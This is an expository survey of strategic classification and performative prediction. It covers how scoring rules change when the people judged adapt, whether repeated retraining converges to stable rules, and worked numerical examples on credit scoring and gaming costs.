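# Regulators that learn while the regulated adapt to them

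## What changes when the people judged by a rule can respond to it?

Banks, tax offices, inspectors and mail filters use rules fitted to data to judge people. The rule-maker sets such a rule and revises it as new data arrive. The regulated parties are the people, firms or programs that the rule applies to. They learn what the rule rewards and change their behaviour, which changes the data that the rule-maker learns from. Economists have studied this loop since the 1970s, and computer scientists have more recently studied it under the names strategic classification and performative prediction. Both groups ask whether the mutual adjustment settles down, what it settles on, who gains, and when one side can mislead the other. The same questions now arise for AI models that oversee other AI models.

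Consumer credit shows how people respond to a rule that judges them. A lender uses its records of who repaid to find figures that predicted repayment, and turns them into a score. In regulated markets it cannot keep the score secret. Fair Isaac Corporation, which produces the FICO score, noted in 2018 that lenders, regulators and consumers all expect to trace how each variable affects the result. So applicants learn what raises their scores, and some of them open a few extra credit lines, which does not make them any more able to repay. *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction* (Gamba and Hennesy, 2024) quotes Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, who worried that scores may no longer mean what they once did "because people are so focused on their scores".

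Gamba and Hennesy then work out how posting a model affects the lender's statistics. Their lender fits an intercept and a slope to clean records of borrowers who never faced a score, and posts the result. New borrowers can raise their reported figure by a fixed amount at some private cost, and they do so whenever the cut in their interest rate is worth more than that cost. Weak borrowers have the strongest incentive, because the interest rate falls fastest at the bottom of the scale. The model described the old borrowers well, but posting it changed what new borrowers report, so when the lender refits the model to the new borrowers, the intercept, the slope or both come out lower.

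### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". Most people now quote a looser version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models a statistician who predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of figures, and people who can inflate each figure at a cost that grows with the square of the inflation. Each person inflates a figure by its weight divided by its cost coefficient, so if the coefficients are equal, people inflate the most heavily weighted figures most. Prediction need not collapse in this case, because everybody inflates a given figure by the same amount, and a statistician who knows the costs can adjust the constant term to offset the inflation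 and predict as well as before. The inflation is still wasteful, since people bear its cost even though the statistician corrects for it.

The Lucas critique applies the same idea to whole economies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas criticised the large statistical models that governments used to compare policies. The models' coefficients described how households and firms behaved, but they had chosen that behaviour because it suited them under the old policy. A new policy changes which behaviour suits them best, so the coefficients change too. One of his examples is the Phillips curve, the tendency of output and employment to be high when inflation is high. In Lucas's version, sellers see the price of their own good but not the general price level, so they mistake part of any unexpected inflation for stronger demand and produce more. While average inflation is steady,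 a statistician finds a reliable trade-off in the data. A government that tries to exploit it by permanently raising inflation gets no extra output, because sellers come to expect the higher rate. Lucas granted that the models forecast the next few quarters well, but he argued that success under one policy is no evidence that they can predict the effects of another. He also thought that people's responses become predictable again when policy follows a rule that everyone knows.

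### Who commits, and who reacts

In game theory, a party's best response is the action that serves it best, given what the other party does. In a Stackelberg game, one party, the leader, commits to an action, and the other, the follower, sees it and best-responds. A lender that publishes its scoring rule and then takes applications is a leader. When the leader commits to the action that gives it the highest payoff, given how the follower will respond, the outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium, and the leader's payoff is its Stackelberg value. In a Nash equilibrium, neither party commits first, and each party's action is a best response to the other's, so neither can gain by changing its action alone.

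A Nash lender takes the applications it receives as fixed and uses the score that best fits them. A Stackelberg lender also considers which applications a different score would have brought in. In Gamba and Hennessy's model, if the reported figure is only a weak guide to repayment, the Stackelberg lender sets a flatter slope than unmanipulated data would support, so that few borrowers inflate their figures. If the figure is a strong guide, the lender sets a steeper slope than those data would support, so that every borrower inflates, and then subtracts the same amount from everyone through the intercept. Its predictions are then as good as if manipulation were impossible.

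Borrowers who respond to a rule often improve the outcome the rule-maker cares about, but the discussion so far has treated their efforts as gaming, which changes only what the rule measures. Podimata's 2025 survey of the field, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, separates causal features, which alter the true outcome when a person changes them, from proxies, which do not. A student who studies harder to get into a college becomes a better candidate, while one who switches schools to improve a class ranking probably does not. The distinction is less clear in real cases. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018), use preparation courses for the SAT, the American college admission test, as their example of gaming, but concede that the courses also teach some of the material. Much of the theory treats every response as gaming, an assumption that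 fits spam filters better than schools.

### The one-shot game

Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer modelled classification as a Stackelberg game in 2011, with spam filtering in mind. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) counts theirs among the first such formulations. In their model, as summarised in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017), a single opponent shifts the whole distribution of data and incurs a penalty equal to the squared distance of the shift. Most later authors build on the version in *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), where each person games the classifier separately. The paper's running example is a school that notices how well the number of books at home predicts a pupil's success. If the school admits pupils on that basis, parents will buy large numbers of books and leave them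 unread.

The game has two players, Jury and Contestant, and two moves.

1. The Jury knows the population, each person's true label h(x), which is +1 or −1, and the cost c(x, y) of changing features x into features y. It publishes a classifier f.
2. The Contestant sees f and moves each person from x to the point y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y).

The Jury's payoff is the share of people whom f labels correctly after the Contestant moves. The correct label is h(x), which is based on a person's original features. Nothing the Contestant does can change that label, so every move is gaming.

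The difficulty of the Jury's problem depends on what it costs people to change their features. Hardt and colleagues concentrate on separable costs, where moving from features x to features y costs max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}. For example, going from owning 50 books to owning 100 costs the price of 50 books, and throwing books away costs nothing. Under separable costs, a person who wants to pass moves to the lowest-cost point that the classifier accepts, so two classifiers with the same lowest-cost accepted point end up accepting exactly the same people. The Jury therefore only needs to choose a cut-off and accept everyone whose features would cost at least that much to acquire. It can find the cut-off with a quick one-dimensional search on a sample of labelled people. The resulting payoff is close to the best available, even when the true labels follow a pattern that no efficient algorithm could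 learn.

Hardt and colleagues prove that with general costs, getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard (no fast method exists unless a central conjecture of computer science is false), even for a Jury that knows every label. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) keeps their definition of the game and studies weaker goals, such as finding a classifier that is only locally best. It therefore matters a good deal whether separable costs are realistic, and there is reason to doubt that they are. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* points out that under separable costs, moving between any two sets of features costs nothing in at least one direction. Gamba and Hennesy object that separable costs rule out quadratic ones. Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification*, instead use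 costs that depend on distance in every direction.

Hardt and colleagues also tested their classifier on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Their cost function was meant to reflect the revenue a spammer loses by changing a review, for example by removing a malicious link. The classifier beat a standard one once there was even a little gaming, even when the assumed costs were somewhat wrong. But the researchers were guessing at what spammers care about, so the test is better evidence of how the classifier handles errors in the model than of how real spammers behave.

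### A bar and the people near it

A simple example with one score and one cutoff shows the main effect. Suppose a lender wants to accept everyone whose true score is at least 600. Passing is worth 1 to an applicant, and each point of score costs c to fake. Nobody will spend more than 1 to gain 1, so an applicant can profitably fake up to 1/c points, or 50 points if c is 0.02. If the lender sets the cutoff at 600, everyone with a true score of at least 550 passes.

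The lender's remedy is to raise the bar by 1/c, to 650. An applicant with a true score of 599 would then have to fake 51 points at a cost of 1.02, which is more than the loan is worth to them, so they give up. An applicant at 600 can just about justify faking the 50 points they need, so the lender again accepts exactly the people it wanted. (Hardt and colleagues label outcomes −1 and +1, so passing is worth 2 in their version and the shift is 2/c.) However, the people faking are now qualified applicants with true scores between 600 and 650, who would have passed the old bar without faking, rather than unqualified ones. Faking costs 0.2 for someone at 640 and the entire value of the loan for someone at 600.

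The bar can also settle below 650. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) show in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* that the Nash equilibria of such a game fill an interval of bars, with the Stackelberg bar at the top. The numbers above illustrate this if true scores are evenly spread. If the bar is 630, everyone with a true score from 580 to 630 applies with exactly 630, and three in five of them are qualified. A lender that takes these applications as given can only accept or reject the whole group, and accepting is right more often than not, so the bar stays. The same reasoning holds for any bar from 625 to 650. Only a lender that considers how applicants would respond to a higher bar has a reason to raise it to 650. Milli and colleagues see a reason not to, because the lower Nash bars burden qualified people less.

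The remedy also requires everyone to face the same c. Suppose half the applicants face a cost of 0.01 a point, perhaps because they can afford advice, while the rest still face 0.02. The correct bar is then 700 for the first half and 650 for the rest. If the lender must use one bar for everyone, say 675, it accepts unqualified people in the first half with true scores as low as 575 and rejects qualified people in the other half with 620. Hu and colleagues prove that every bar worth considering errs in this direction, accepting unqualified people whose gaming costs are low and rejecting qualified people whose costs are high. Even full knowledge of the costs cannot remove these errors as long as the lender cannot tell the groups apart or may not treat them differently.

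### The score example

Many rules give a number rather than the yes or no that a bar gives. For those rules, a still smaller model is useful, which we call the score example. It combines the regression set-up from *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) with the quadratic cost of gaming used in that paper's simulations.

Each person has a trait x₀, with mean 0 and variance 1 across the population. The outcome that the rule-maker wants to predict equals x₀. The rule-maker sees only a score, and predicts θ times that score. Everyone adds the same amount μ to the score, so the score is x₀ + μ. Adding μ raises a person's prediction by θμ and costs λμ²/2, where λ measures how expensive gaming is. The net gain, θμ − λμ²/2, is largest at

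μ = θ/λ.

People game a rule more when it gives the score more weight, and less when gaming costs more. This is Hennessy and Goodhart's "weight divided by cost" again.

Now the rule-maker. Its error on one person is x₀ − θ(x₀ + μ), or (1 − θ)x₀ − θμ. Square this, average over the population, and take half:

loss = ½[(1 − θ)² + μ²θ²].

The term (1 − θ)² is the price of ignoring real differences between people, and it pushes θ up towards 1. The term μ²θ² is the price of taking the inflation at face value, and it pushes θ down. For a given μ the loss is smallest at

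θ = 1/(1 + μ²).

Suppose λ = 1. If nobody gamed the rule, θ = 1 would predict perfectly. Once the rule-maker uses θ = 1, though, everyone adds 1 to their score, a full standard deviation, and the loss is ½. The best fit to those inflated scores is θ = ½. Under θ = ½, people add only ½, and the best fit to those scores is θ = 0.8, so people then add 0.8. Whether repeated refitting eventually settles on a single θ depends on λ.

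The rule in the score example has no constant term, which makes the rule-maker's task artificially hard. If everyone adds the same μ, a rule with a constant term could predict (x₀ + μ) − μ and be right every time, which is the correction that Hennessy and Goodhart derive. But the loss remains under the more realistic assumption that people differ in their ability to game. Suppose a person adds gμ, where g has variance 1 across people and is unrelated to x₀. For instance, half the people cannot game at all and the other half add 2μ. The rule-maker can subtract the average inflation but cannot tell who inflated their score. The remaining inflation has variance μ², and the loss, even with the best constant, is again ½[(1 − θ)² + μ²θ²]. This loss comes from the uneven gaming, which the single μ in the example stands in for.

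The example also helps with regret, the usual yardstick for a party that learns over many rounds. Regret is how much worse the learner did than the best single action in hindsight, with the other side's moves held fixed. Suppose the rule-maker sticks to θ = 1 for 100 rounds while people add 1 each time. Its total loss is 50. Against the same inflated scores, θ = ½ would have lost 25, so its regret is 25. But people would not have gone on adding 1 under θ = ½. Dong and colleagues therefore use Stackelberg regret, which compares the learner with the best fixed rule while letting people respond to that rule as they would have done. Writing L(μ, θ) for the loss and μ(θ) for the best response to θ, the two measures over rounds t are

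regret = Σ L(μₜ, θₜ) − min over θ of Σ L(μₜ, θ)

Stackelberg regret = Σ L(μₜ, θₜ) − min over θ of Σ L(μ(θ), θ).

When people add only ½, the rule θ = ½ loses about 0.156 per round, or 15.6 in total. The stubborn rule-maker's Stackelberg regret is at least 34. A learner can have no ordinary regret and still have a lot of Stackelberg regret, because it never finds out how people would have behaved under a rule it did not try.

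### What one round leaves out

The Jury does well in the one-shot game because it knows so much. Dong and colleagues note that both early models assume the rule-maker knows people's true features, before any manipulation, and a cost of gaming that is the same for everybody. A real lender knows neither and has to learn from the applications that each version of its score brings in. Applicants are learning too, and Podimata remarks that they seldom know the whole rule. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to trade tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. Such knowledge spreads gradually, so at any moment people's response to a rule may be far from the best one.

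The two sides may also learn at different speeds. Zrnic and colleagues imagine a spam filter that retrains every couple of hours and spammers who rewrite their emails once a week. The spammers do better to write for the filter that will exist after it has reacted to them, because the one in force when they write will last only a couple of hours.

A myopic party maximises today's payoff, whereas a patient one gives up some of it to influence the rules it will face later. This is impossible in a one-shot game, which has no later rounds. Zrnic and colleagues cite ride-sharing drivers who, on some platforms, agreed to log off all at once. The pricing algorithm detected a shortage of cars and raised fares, and the drivers logged back on to collect the higher fares.

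## Does repeated retraining settle down?

When a lender's scoring model stops predicting well, the lender usually retrains it on newer applications. This works if applicants have changed for reasons unrelated to the model. But if they changed in response to the model, they will change again in response to the new one, and the lender may have to keep retraining indefinitely.

Economists first met the problem in forecasting. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast changes what people do and so makes the forecast wrong. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave an answer in the 1950s, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) retell in their survey *Performative Prediction*. Suppose the outcome is a number between 0 and 1 that depends continuously on the published forecast. Plotted against the forecast, the outcome is a curve that starts on or above the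 diagonal where the two are equal and ends on or below it, so the curve must meet the diagonal somewhere. At that point the forecast comes true even though everybody has read it, but a forecaster who keeps revising may never reach it.

### Stable rules and optimal rules

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) brought this problem into machine learning. The name comes from the philosophy of language, where "I apologise" is a performative utterance because saying it is how one apologises. The paper's central concept is the distribution map, which assigns to each rule θ the data D(θ) that people produce once the rule is in force. The map doesn't specify why the data might depend on the rule. Gaming is one reason, but there are others. A bank that predicts default and charges a higher interest rate makes default more likely, and a navigation service that recommends an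 empty road fills it. The map also assumes that the data depend only on the current rule, not on earlier ones, so the same rule always produces the same data.

The performative risk of a rule is its average loss on the data that it produces itself:

PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ) over data z from D(θ).

The optimal rule has the lowest performative risk. A rule θ is stable if no other rule does better on D(θ), the data that θ itself produces. Perdomo and colleagues point out that in strategic classification the optimal rule is the Stackelberg equilibrium. The Nash lender of the previous section ends up with a stable rule.

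Their example of a biased coin shows how the stable and optimal rules can differ. A feature X is +1 or −1, and the chance of heads is ½ + mX + εθX, where m is the coin's own bias and ε is how strongly the prediction influences the outcome. The rule predicts that the chance of heads is ½ + θX. The stable rule is θ = m/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is θ = m/(1 − 2ε). If m = ε = 0.2 and X = +1, the stable rule predicts heads with probability 75%, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal rule predicts 83%, but heads comes up only 77% of the time. Its average squared error is still lower (0.183 against 0.188), because the exaggerated prediction makes the outcome more certain and so easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this way of lowering error "steering", as opposed to "learning".

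A rule-maker can check whether a rule is stable by refitting it to current data and seeing whether it changes, but has no similar check for whether the rule is optimal, because current data do not show how people would behave under an untried rule. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable rule to an echo chamber, where nothing people hear challenges what they already believe.

### The convergence theorem

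Perdomo and colleagues ask when repeated retraining reaches a stable rule. Their answer uses three constants.

- The loss is γ-strongly convex if, for every data point, it curves upwards at least as sharply as a bowl of curvature γ when the rule changes.
- The loss is β-smooth if moving a data point by a distance of 1 changes the gradient (the slope of the loss as the rule varies) by at most β. The original theorem puts the same limit on how fast the gradient changes with the rule.
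- The distribution map is ε-sensitive if moving the rule by a distance of 1 shifts the data by at most ε. The measure of the shift is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one would have to carry the points to turn one data set into the other.

If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable rule, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. The proof shows that refitting brings any two rules closer together.

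1. Take two rules a distance r apart. The data they produce differ by at most εr.
2. Refit to each data set. At the rule that best fits the second data set, the average gradient on that data set is zero. On the first data set, the average gradient at the same rule is therefore at most βεr.
3. Because the loss is strongly convex, the gradient at a distance s from the best fit is at least γs. So the two refitted rules are at most (εβ/γ)r apart.

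By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a map that shrinks every distance by a constant factor has exactly one fixed point. Here that point is the stable rule. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ, so the error falls geometrically, which mathematicians call a linear rate. If εβ/γ = ½, ten rounds cut the error to less than a thousandth of its initial size. Perdomo and colleagues also show that every optimal rule lies within 2Lε/γ of every stable one, where L limits how fast the loss changes as a data point moves. So when people respond weakly, a rule-maker loses little by choosing a stable rule instead of an optimal one.

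If any one of the three conditions is missing, retraining can fail to settle. Suppose the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y equals εθ. For a given y, the loss is a straight line in θ, so its minimum is at one end of the range and retraining always sets θ to −1 or 1. If θ is positive, y is positive, and retraining sets θ to −1. Then y is negative, and retraining sets θ back to 1. This cycle repeats forever, however small ε is.

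In Perdomo and colleagues' best-known counterexample, people's response to the rule jumps. The rule is a single prediction θ between 0 and 1, and the loss is the squared error. The outcome is 0 if θ is at least ½, and 1 if θ is below ½. A rule-maker that predicts 1 sees 0, so it predicts 0 next, sees 1, and returns to predicting 1. It repeats this cycle forever, with a loss of 1 every round. No stable rule exists, but the optimal rule, θ = ½, has a loss of only ¼.

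Such jumps arise whenever somebody acts on a prediction only past a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of Wisconsin public schools, which give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, so the actual chance of graduating jumps at that point. Doctors create the same kind of jump when they treat only patients whose predicted risk is above a certain level.

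### A test on credit data

Perdomo and colleagues tried retraining on a credit-scoring data set from the data-competition site Kaggle. They used ten features for each of 18,357 people, about 45% of whom had defaulted. They let applicants game three of the features: the share of their credit they used, their number of open credit lines, and their number of property loans. The bank fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, with a penalty on large weights to make the loss strongly convex. Each applicant then shifted every gameable feature by ε times its weight in the model, in the direction that lowered the predicted risk.

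The rule settled within a few rounds when ε was small and never settled when ε was large. In a version with only two features, the researchers could plot the rule's path, which swung back and forth for large ε and stopped close to the optimum for small ε.

The theorem covers only one of the values of ε that the researchers tried. By their constants, γ was about 0.054 and β at least 2, so ε had to be below about 0.027, and only 0.01 met that condition. At that value, a feature with a weight of 1 moves by a hundredth of a standard deviation, which is hardly gaming. They also tested a slower method that takes one small step towards the best fit each round. It converged for the small values of ε, even though none of the values met the condition for that method. The conditions are therefore sufficient but stricter than necessary, and a rule-maker that fails them has learned little about whether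 its own retraining will settle.

### The score example, run to the end

In the score example people add μ = θ/λ to their scores, and the best fit to the inflated scores is 1/(1 + μ²). One round of retraining therefore turns the weight θ into

λ²/(λ² + θ²).

With λ = 1, the weights run 1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.61, 0.73, 0.65 and settle at 0.682. Near the end, each weight falls on the opposite side of 0.682 from the one before, and is about 64% as far away. The loss at this stable weight is 0.159 a round. The optimal weight is lower, at 0.590, because people game less when the weight is lower, and its loss is 0.145 a round. But a rule-maker that uses 0.590 and then refits to the resulting data will get 0.742, so it has to stop refitting to keep the better rule.

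Now suppose gaming is a quarter as hard, so that λ = 0.25. The weight starts at 1, drops to 0.059, jumps to 0.948, drops to 0.065, and soon alternates between 0.933 and 0.067. At the high weight, people inflate their scores by 3.7 standard deviations, so the rule-maker cuts the weight to nearly zero. People then have little to gain and nearly stop gaming, which makes the score informative again, and the rule-maker raises the weight. Its loss alternates between 6.06 and 0.44, an average of about 3.25 per round, compared with 0.5 if it ignored the score.

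A stable weight exists at λ = 0.25, at 0.345 with a loss of 0.328, but retraining keeps overshooting it. Close to a stable weight θ*, each refit multiplies the error by −2(1 − θ*). The error shrinks only if θ* is above ½, which requires λ to be above 0.5. The cycle gives the same boundary. If retraining alternates between two weights, they must add up to 1 and multiply to λ², and two different numbers can do both only if λ is below 0.5.

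| | λ = 1 | λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable weight (loss) | 0.682 (0.159) | 0.345 (0.328) |
| Optimal weight (loss) | 0.590 (0.145) | 0.282 (0.308) |
| Full refit each round | settles at 0.682 | alternates between 0.933 and 0.067 (average loss 3.25) |
| Halfway to the refit each round | settles at 0.682 | settles at 0.345 |

The example also shows why a theorem of this kind doesn't cover every case in which retraining settles. The proof requires refitting to bring every pair of rules closer together, which happens here only if λ is above about 0.65. When λ is between 0.5 and 0.65, some pairs move apart at first, but retraining still settles.

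### Slower updates

In the last row of the table, the rule-maker moves halfway to the refitted weight each time instead of adopting it. With λ = 0.25, the weights are then 1, 0.529, 0.356, 0.343, 0.345. Half-steps remove most of the overshoot that made full refitting fail. Near the stable weight, each half-step multiplies the error by θ* − ½, which is always smaller than ½ in size, so the error shrinks however easy gaming is.

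This remedy works because people's response counteracts changes in the rule. More weight leads to more gaming, so a lower weight then fits better. Many responses instead reinforce the change. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) describes a video platform that displays a video more prominently the longer it expects people to watch it. Let q be the part of watch time due to the video's quality, measured from the average, and let p be the platform's prediction. The actual watch time is q + bp, where b is the strength of the platform's influence. Each refit replaces p with q + bp. If b = 3, each refit changes the prediction by three times as much as the last one did, and moving only halfway to the new prediction still doubles the change each time.

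Hardt's remedy is a penalty k on large predictions, which changes the refitted prediction to (q + bp)/(1 + k). Retraining then converges exactly when |b| < 1 + k. With b = 3, k = 6 and q = 1, the predictions run 0, 0.143, 0.204 and approach 0.25. In the limit, each prediction is only a quarter of the video's quality, but the videos are in the right order. The unpenalised problem also has a stable prediction, q/(1 − b), which here equals −q/2. No sensible platform would want this rule, which is stable because the platform would hide the good videos it predicted would do badly, and they would then do badly.

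Hardt also shows that two refits are enough to measure the influence. In his model each change in the prediction is a fixed multiple of the one before, so the ratio of two successive changes gives b, and the rule-maker can calculate the stable point and go directly to it. In the score example with λ = 1, the same calculation on the first three weights gives 0.688, close to the true 0.682. With λ = 0.25 it gives 0.516, far from 0.345, because people's response there is strongly curved, while in Hardt's model it is a straight line. The ratio also stops measuring the influence if people's response drifts between rounds.

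### Data from earlier rounds

A rule-maker usually also has data from earlier rounds. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) prove that the rate in Perdomo and colleagues' theorem is exact for the hardest problems, so no better analysis of ordinary retraining could improve it. They also study fitting each new rule to an equal mix of data from the last two rounds. In a related setting, ordinary retraining is guaranteed to settle if a measure of response strength stays below 1, and the mix raises that limit to about 1.155. Under Perdomo and colleagues' own assumptions, they prove that no mixture of past data can guarantee a shrinking factor smaller than half the original one.

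The experiment used the same Kaggle data. Using two rounds of data instead of one nearly halved the change in loss after each deployment, especially early on. Adding more rounds helped less and less, while the time and memory needed grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

Pooling two rounds also breaks the cycle in the score example at λ = 0.25, but slowly. After twenty rounds the weight still swings between about 0.28 and 0.43, while the half-step came within 0.002 of the stable weight in three rounds. A rule-maker that can choose how far to move the weight would do better to take smaller steps than to pool rounds.

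### People who respond late

In the models so far, everyone responds to the current rule at once. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the rule. In one of its examples, news of the rule spreads gradually, so one group responds to the current rule, the next group to the rule before it, and so on. In another, a fixed share of the population catches up with the current rule each round.

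If ε now limits the effect of the previous data as well as that of the rule, retraining is guaranteed to converge under a stricter condition, ε(1 + β/γ) < 1. With β = γ, the limit on ε falls from 1 to ½. Brown and colleagues show that this can matter, using an example in which the outcome equals 1 + ε × (last outcome) + ε × (rule) and the rule-maker always predicts the last outcome. With ε = 0.4, the predictions converge to 5. With ε = 0.6, they run 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and grow without limit.

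A rule-maker can also wait for people to finish responding before it refits. Brown and colleagues prove that this method also converges when the response is weak enough. Waiting generally takes more rounds but can need fewer refits. In their example with ε = 0.6, waiting does not help. The outcome settles above any prediction the rule-maker holds, so no stable rule exists.

Delay is not always harmful, however. In the score example with λ = 0.25, suppose people start out not gaming, and each round everyone closes half the gap between their current inflation and their best response. Full refitting then gives the weights 1, 0.2, 0.338, 0.346, 0.345, which no longer cycle. When people adapt slowly, the effect is the same as when the rule-maker updates slowly. In Brown and colleagues' example, the past adds to the response, so a rule left in place eventually has a larger effect. In the score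 example, the eventual response is the same as it was without the delay and only takes longer to arrive. A later section covers how the relative speed of the two sides affects who gains.

Delay also affects people unequally while the rule is still changing. In the slides for a talk on this work, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2021) describe a simulation with three groups of loan applicants. One group responds to the rule immediately, another responds one round late, and the third responds two rounds late. The quickest group gained most from gaming until the rule settled, after which all three did equally well. If the rule never settles, the quickest group may keep its advantage.

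### Neural networks

The theorem requires a loss that is strongly convex in the rule's parameters, and neural networks do not have one. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) work with the rule's predictions instead, because common losses such as the squared error are strongly convex in the prediction, whatever the network's structure. People also react to what a model predicts about them and never see its weights, so it makes more sense to limit how the data respond to predictions. This approach requires a stricter measure of how far the data shift. If the earth mover's distance is used instead, they construct a case in which retraining alternates between two models forever, however weakly the data respond.

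The researchers tested a small network, with six hidden units, on the Kaggle credit data. An applicant at risk of rejection swapped the gameable features for those of another person chosen at random. The chance of a swap was the predicted risk plus a constant, and they rescaled the predictions so that the total never exceeded 1. Retraining settled when the constant was 0.7 or 0.9, as their theory implies. But with a constant of 0.9, the chance of a swap is between 90% and 100% for everybody, so the data barely depend on the network's predictions. The experiment shows that retraining a network can settle when people's response hardly depends on the network. It is much weaker evidence that retraining settles when people study a model and adapt to it.

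### Alternating between rules

When people respond strongly to a rule, even finding a stable one may be infeasible. Farina and Perdomo report a recent proof that the problem is PPAD-hard once εβ/γ is clearly above 1, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of fixed-point problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. The difficulty disappears if the rule-maker may pick a rule at random from a collection for each prediction. Such a mixture is stable if no single rule would have done better on the pooled data the mixture produces.

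Farina and Perdomo prove that any learner with low regret yields a nearly stable mixture of rules, without assuming anything about how people respond. The result follows closely from the definitions, because regret compares the learner with the best single rule on the data that arrived, and the stability of a mixture is the same comparison. After T rounds, the mixture of all the rules used falls short of stability by the regret divided by T.

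In the example that produced 1, 0, 1, 0, a rule-maker could alternate between predicting 0.49 and 0.51. It would see equal numbers of ones and zeros and lose 0.26 a round, while the best single prediction, ½, would lose 0.25 on the same outcomes. Retraining on only the latest round has no such guarantee. In the score example's cycle, the rule-maker lost 3.25 a round, while a constant weight of 0.125 would have lost 0.44 on the same scores. Retraining on all the data so far meets Farina and Perdomo's conditions, and so does taking small gradient steps.

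A stable mixture can still be a poor one, because low regret does not guarantee low Stackelberg regret. Reaching a mixture also takes many deployments, which are often scarcer than data. A large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but replace its model only a few dozen times a year. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduce the number of deployments exponentially, to roughly the number of parameters times the logarithm of the accuracy wanted. That is practical for a scorecard with ten weights but not for a neural network with millions, and their method needs a convex loss in any case. They also show that when εβ/γ is at most 1, the average of the rules in their mixture is itself a stable rule, so randomising loses nothing in the cases the original theorem covered.

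### How much does anyone know about the response?

All these guarantees except those for mixtures depend on how strongly people respond, which rule-makers rarely know. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sorts methods by how much the rule-maker knows about the distribution map. A rule-maker that can simulate people's response can retrain in the simulation as often as it likes before deploying a rule. One that only sees samples must either deploy each rule to learn its effect or estimate a model of the response and accept the error in the estimate.

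The experiments by Perdomo, Brown, Mofakhami, Khorsandi and their colleagues all used the same Kaggle credit data and generated applicants' responses by formula. They can therefore check the mathematics, but cannot show how strongly real borrowers react. Brown and colleagues concede in their slides that there is no clear way to measure the sensitivity their theorem depends on. Part of the difficulty is that the constant ε limits the response to every possible change of rule, while a lender sees only responses to the changes it has made. The lender can use its records to find a lower bound on ε, but not an upper bound.

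The usual assumption that influence is weak and smooth looks doubtful where researchers have field data. Farina and Perdomo call it "patently false in practice", citing work on medicine, education and online search. Mofakhami and colleagues add that people often react to decisions rather than to the predictions behind them, and a decision can flip when a prediction barely changes. A rule-maker can at least watch how its rule changes with each retraining. If successive changes alternate in sign and do not shrink, as in the score example at λ = 0.25, it is probably overshooting and should take smaller steps. If they keep the same sign and grow, smaller steps will only delay the problem, and the rule-maker needs something like Hardt's penalty.

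## How can a rule-maker find the best rule, and what does the search cost?

Once retraining has settled, the rule-maker has a stable rule but cannot tell from its current data whether another rule would do better. In the score example with λ = 1, the loss once people have responded is ½[(1 − θ)² + θ⁴]. Its slope at the stable weight of 0.682 is about 0.32, so a slightly lower weight would do better. All of that slope comes from how inflation changes with the weight, and a rule-maker that has used only one weight has no data on that change.

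The stable rule can even be the worst one available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs such a case, shown here with simple numbers. The rule θ lies between −1 and 1, every data point z equals 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. For a given z the best fit is θ = z, so each refit multiplies the rule by 0.75 and the rule shrinks to 0. But a rule's loss on its own data is −θ²/4, which is highest at 0. A rule-maker that starts at θ = 1 therefore has the lowest possible loss, and retraining moves it to the highest. This case meets the condition for convergence. The guarantee that stable and optimal rules lie close together also holds, but the distance it allows here covers the whole range of rules.

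The rule-maker therefore has to try other rules on real people, and some of those rules will be bad. Stackelberg regret measures the resulting loss, and a search succeeds if the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

### Nudging the rule

Dong and colleagues study a setting in which people arrive one at a time. The rule-maker sees the features each person reports and then their true label, but never their original features or their costs of gaming.

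1. It adds a small random nudge of size δ to its current rule.
2. It deploys the nudged rule and records the loss on the next person.
3. It estimates the slope as the loss times the direction of the nudge times d/δ, where d is the number of weights.
4. It moves the current rule a short way downhill.

In the score example, the rule-maker nudges the rule up or down by 0.1 from 0.682. The loss is 0.211 after the upward nudge and 0.145 after the downward one, which gives slope estimates of 2.11 and −1.45. Their average, 0.33, is close to the true slope because each loss already includes people's response. But each estimate alone is several times too large in magnitude, and the one from the downward nudge has the wrong sign, so the rule-maker has to take many small steps for the errors to cancel.

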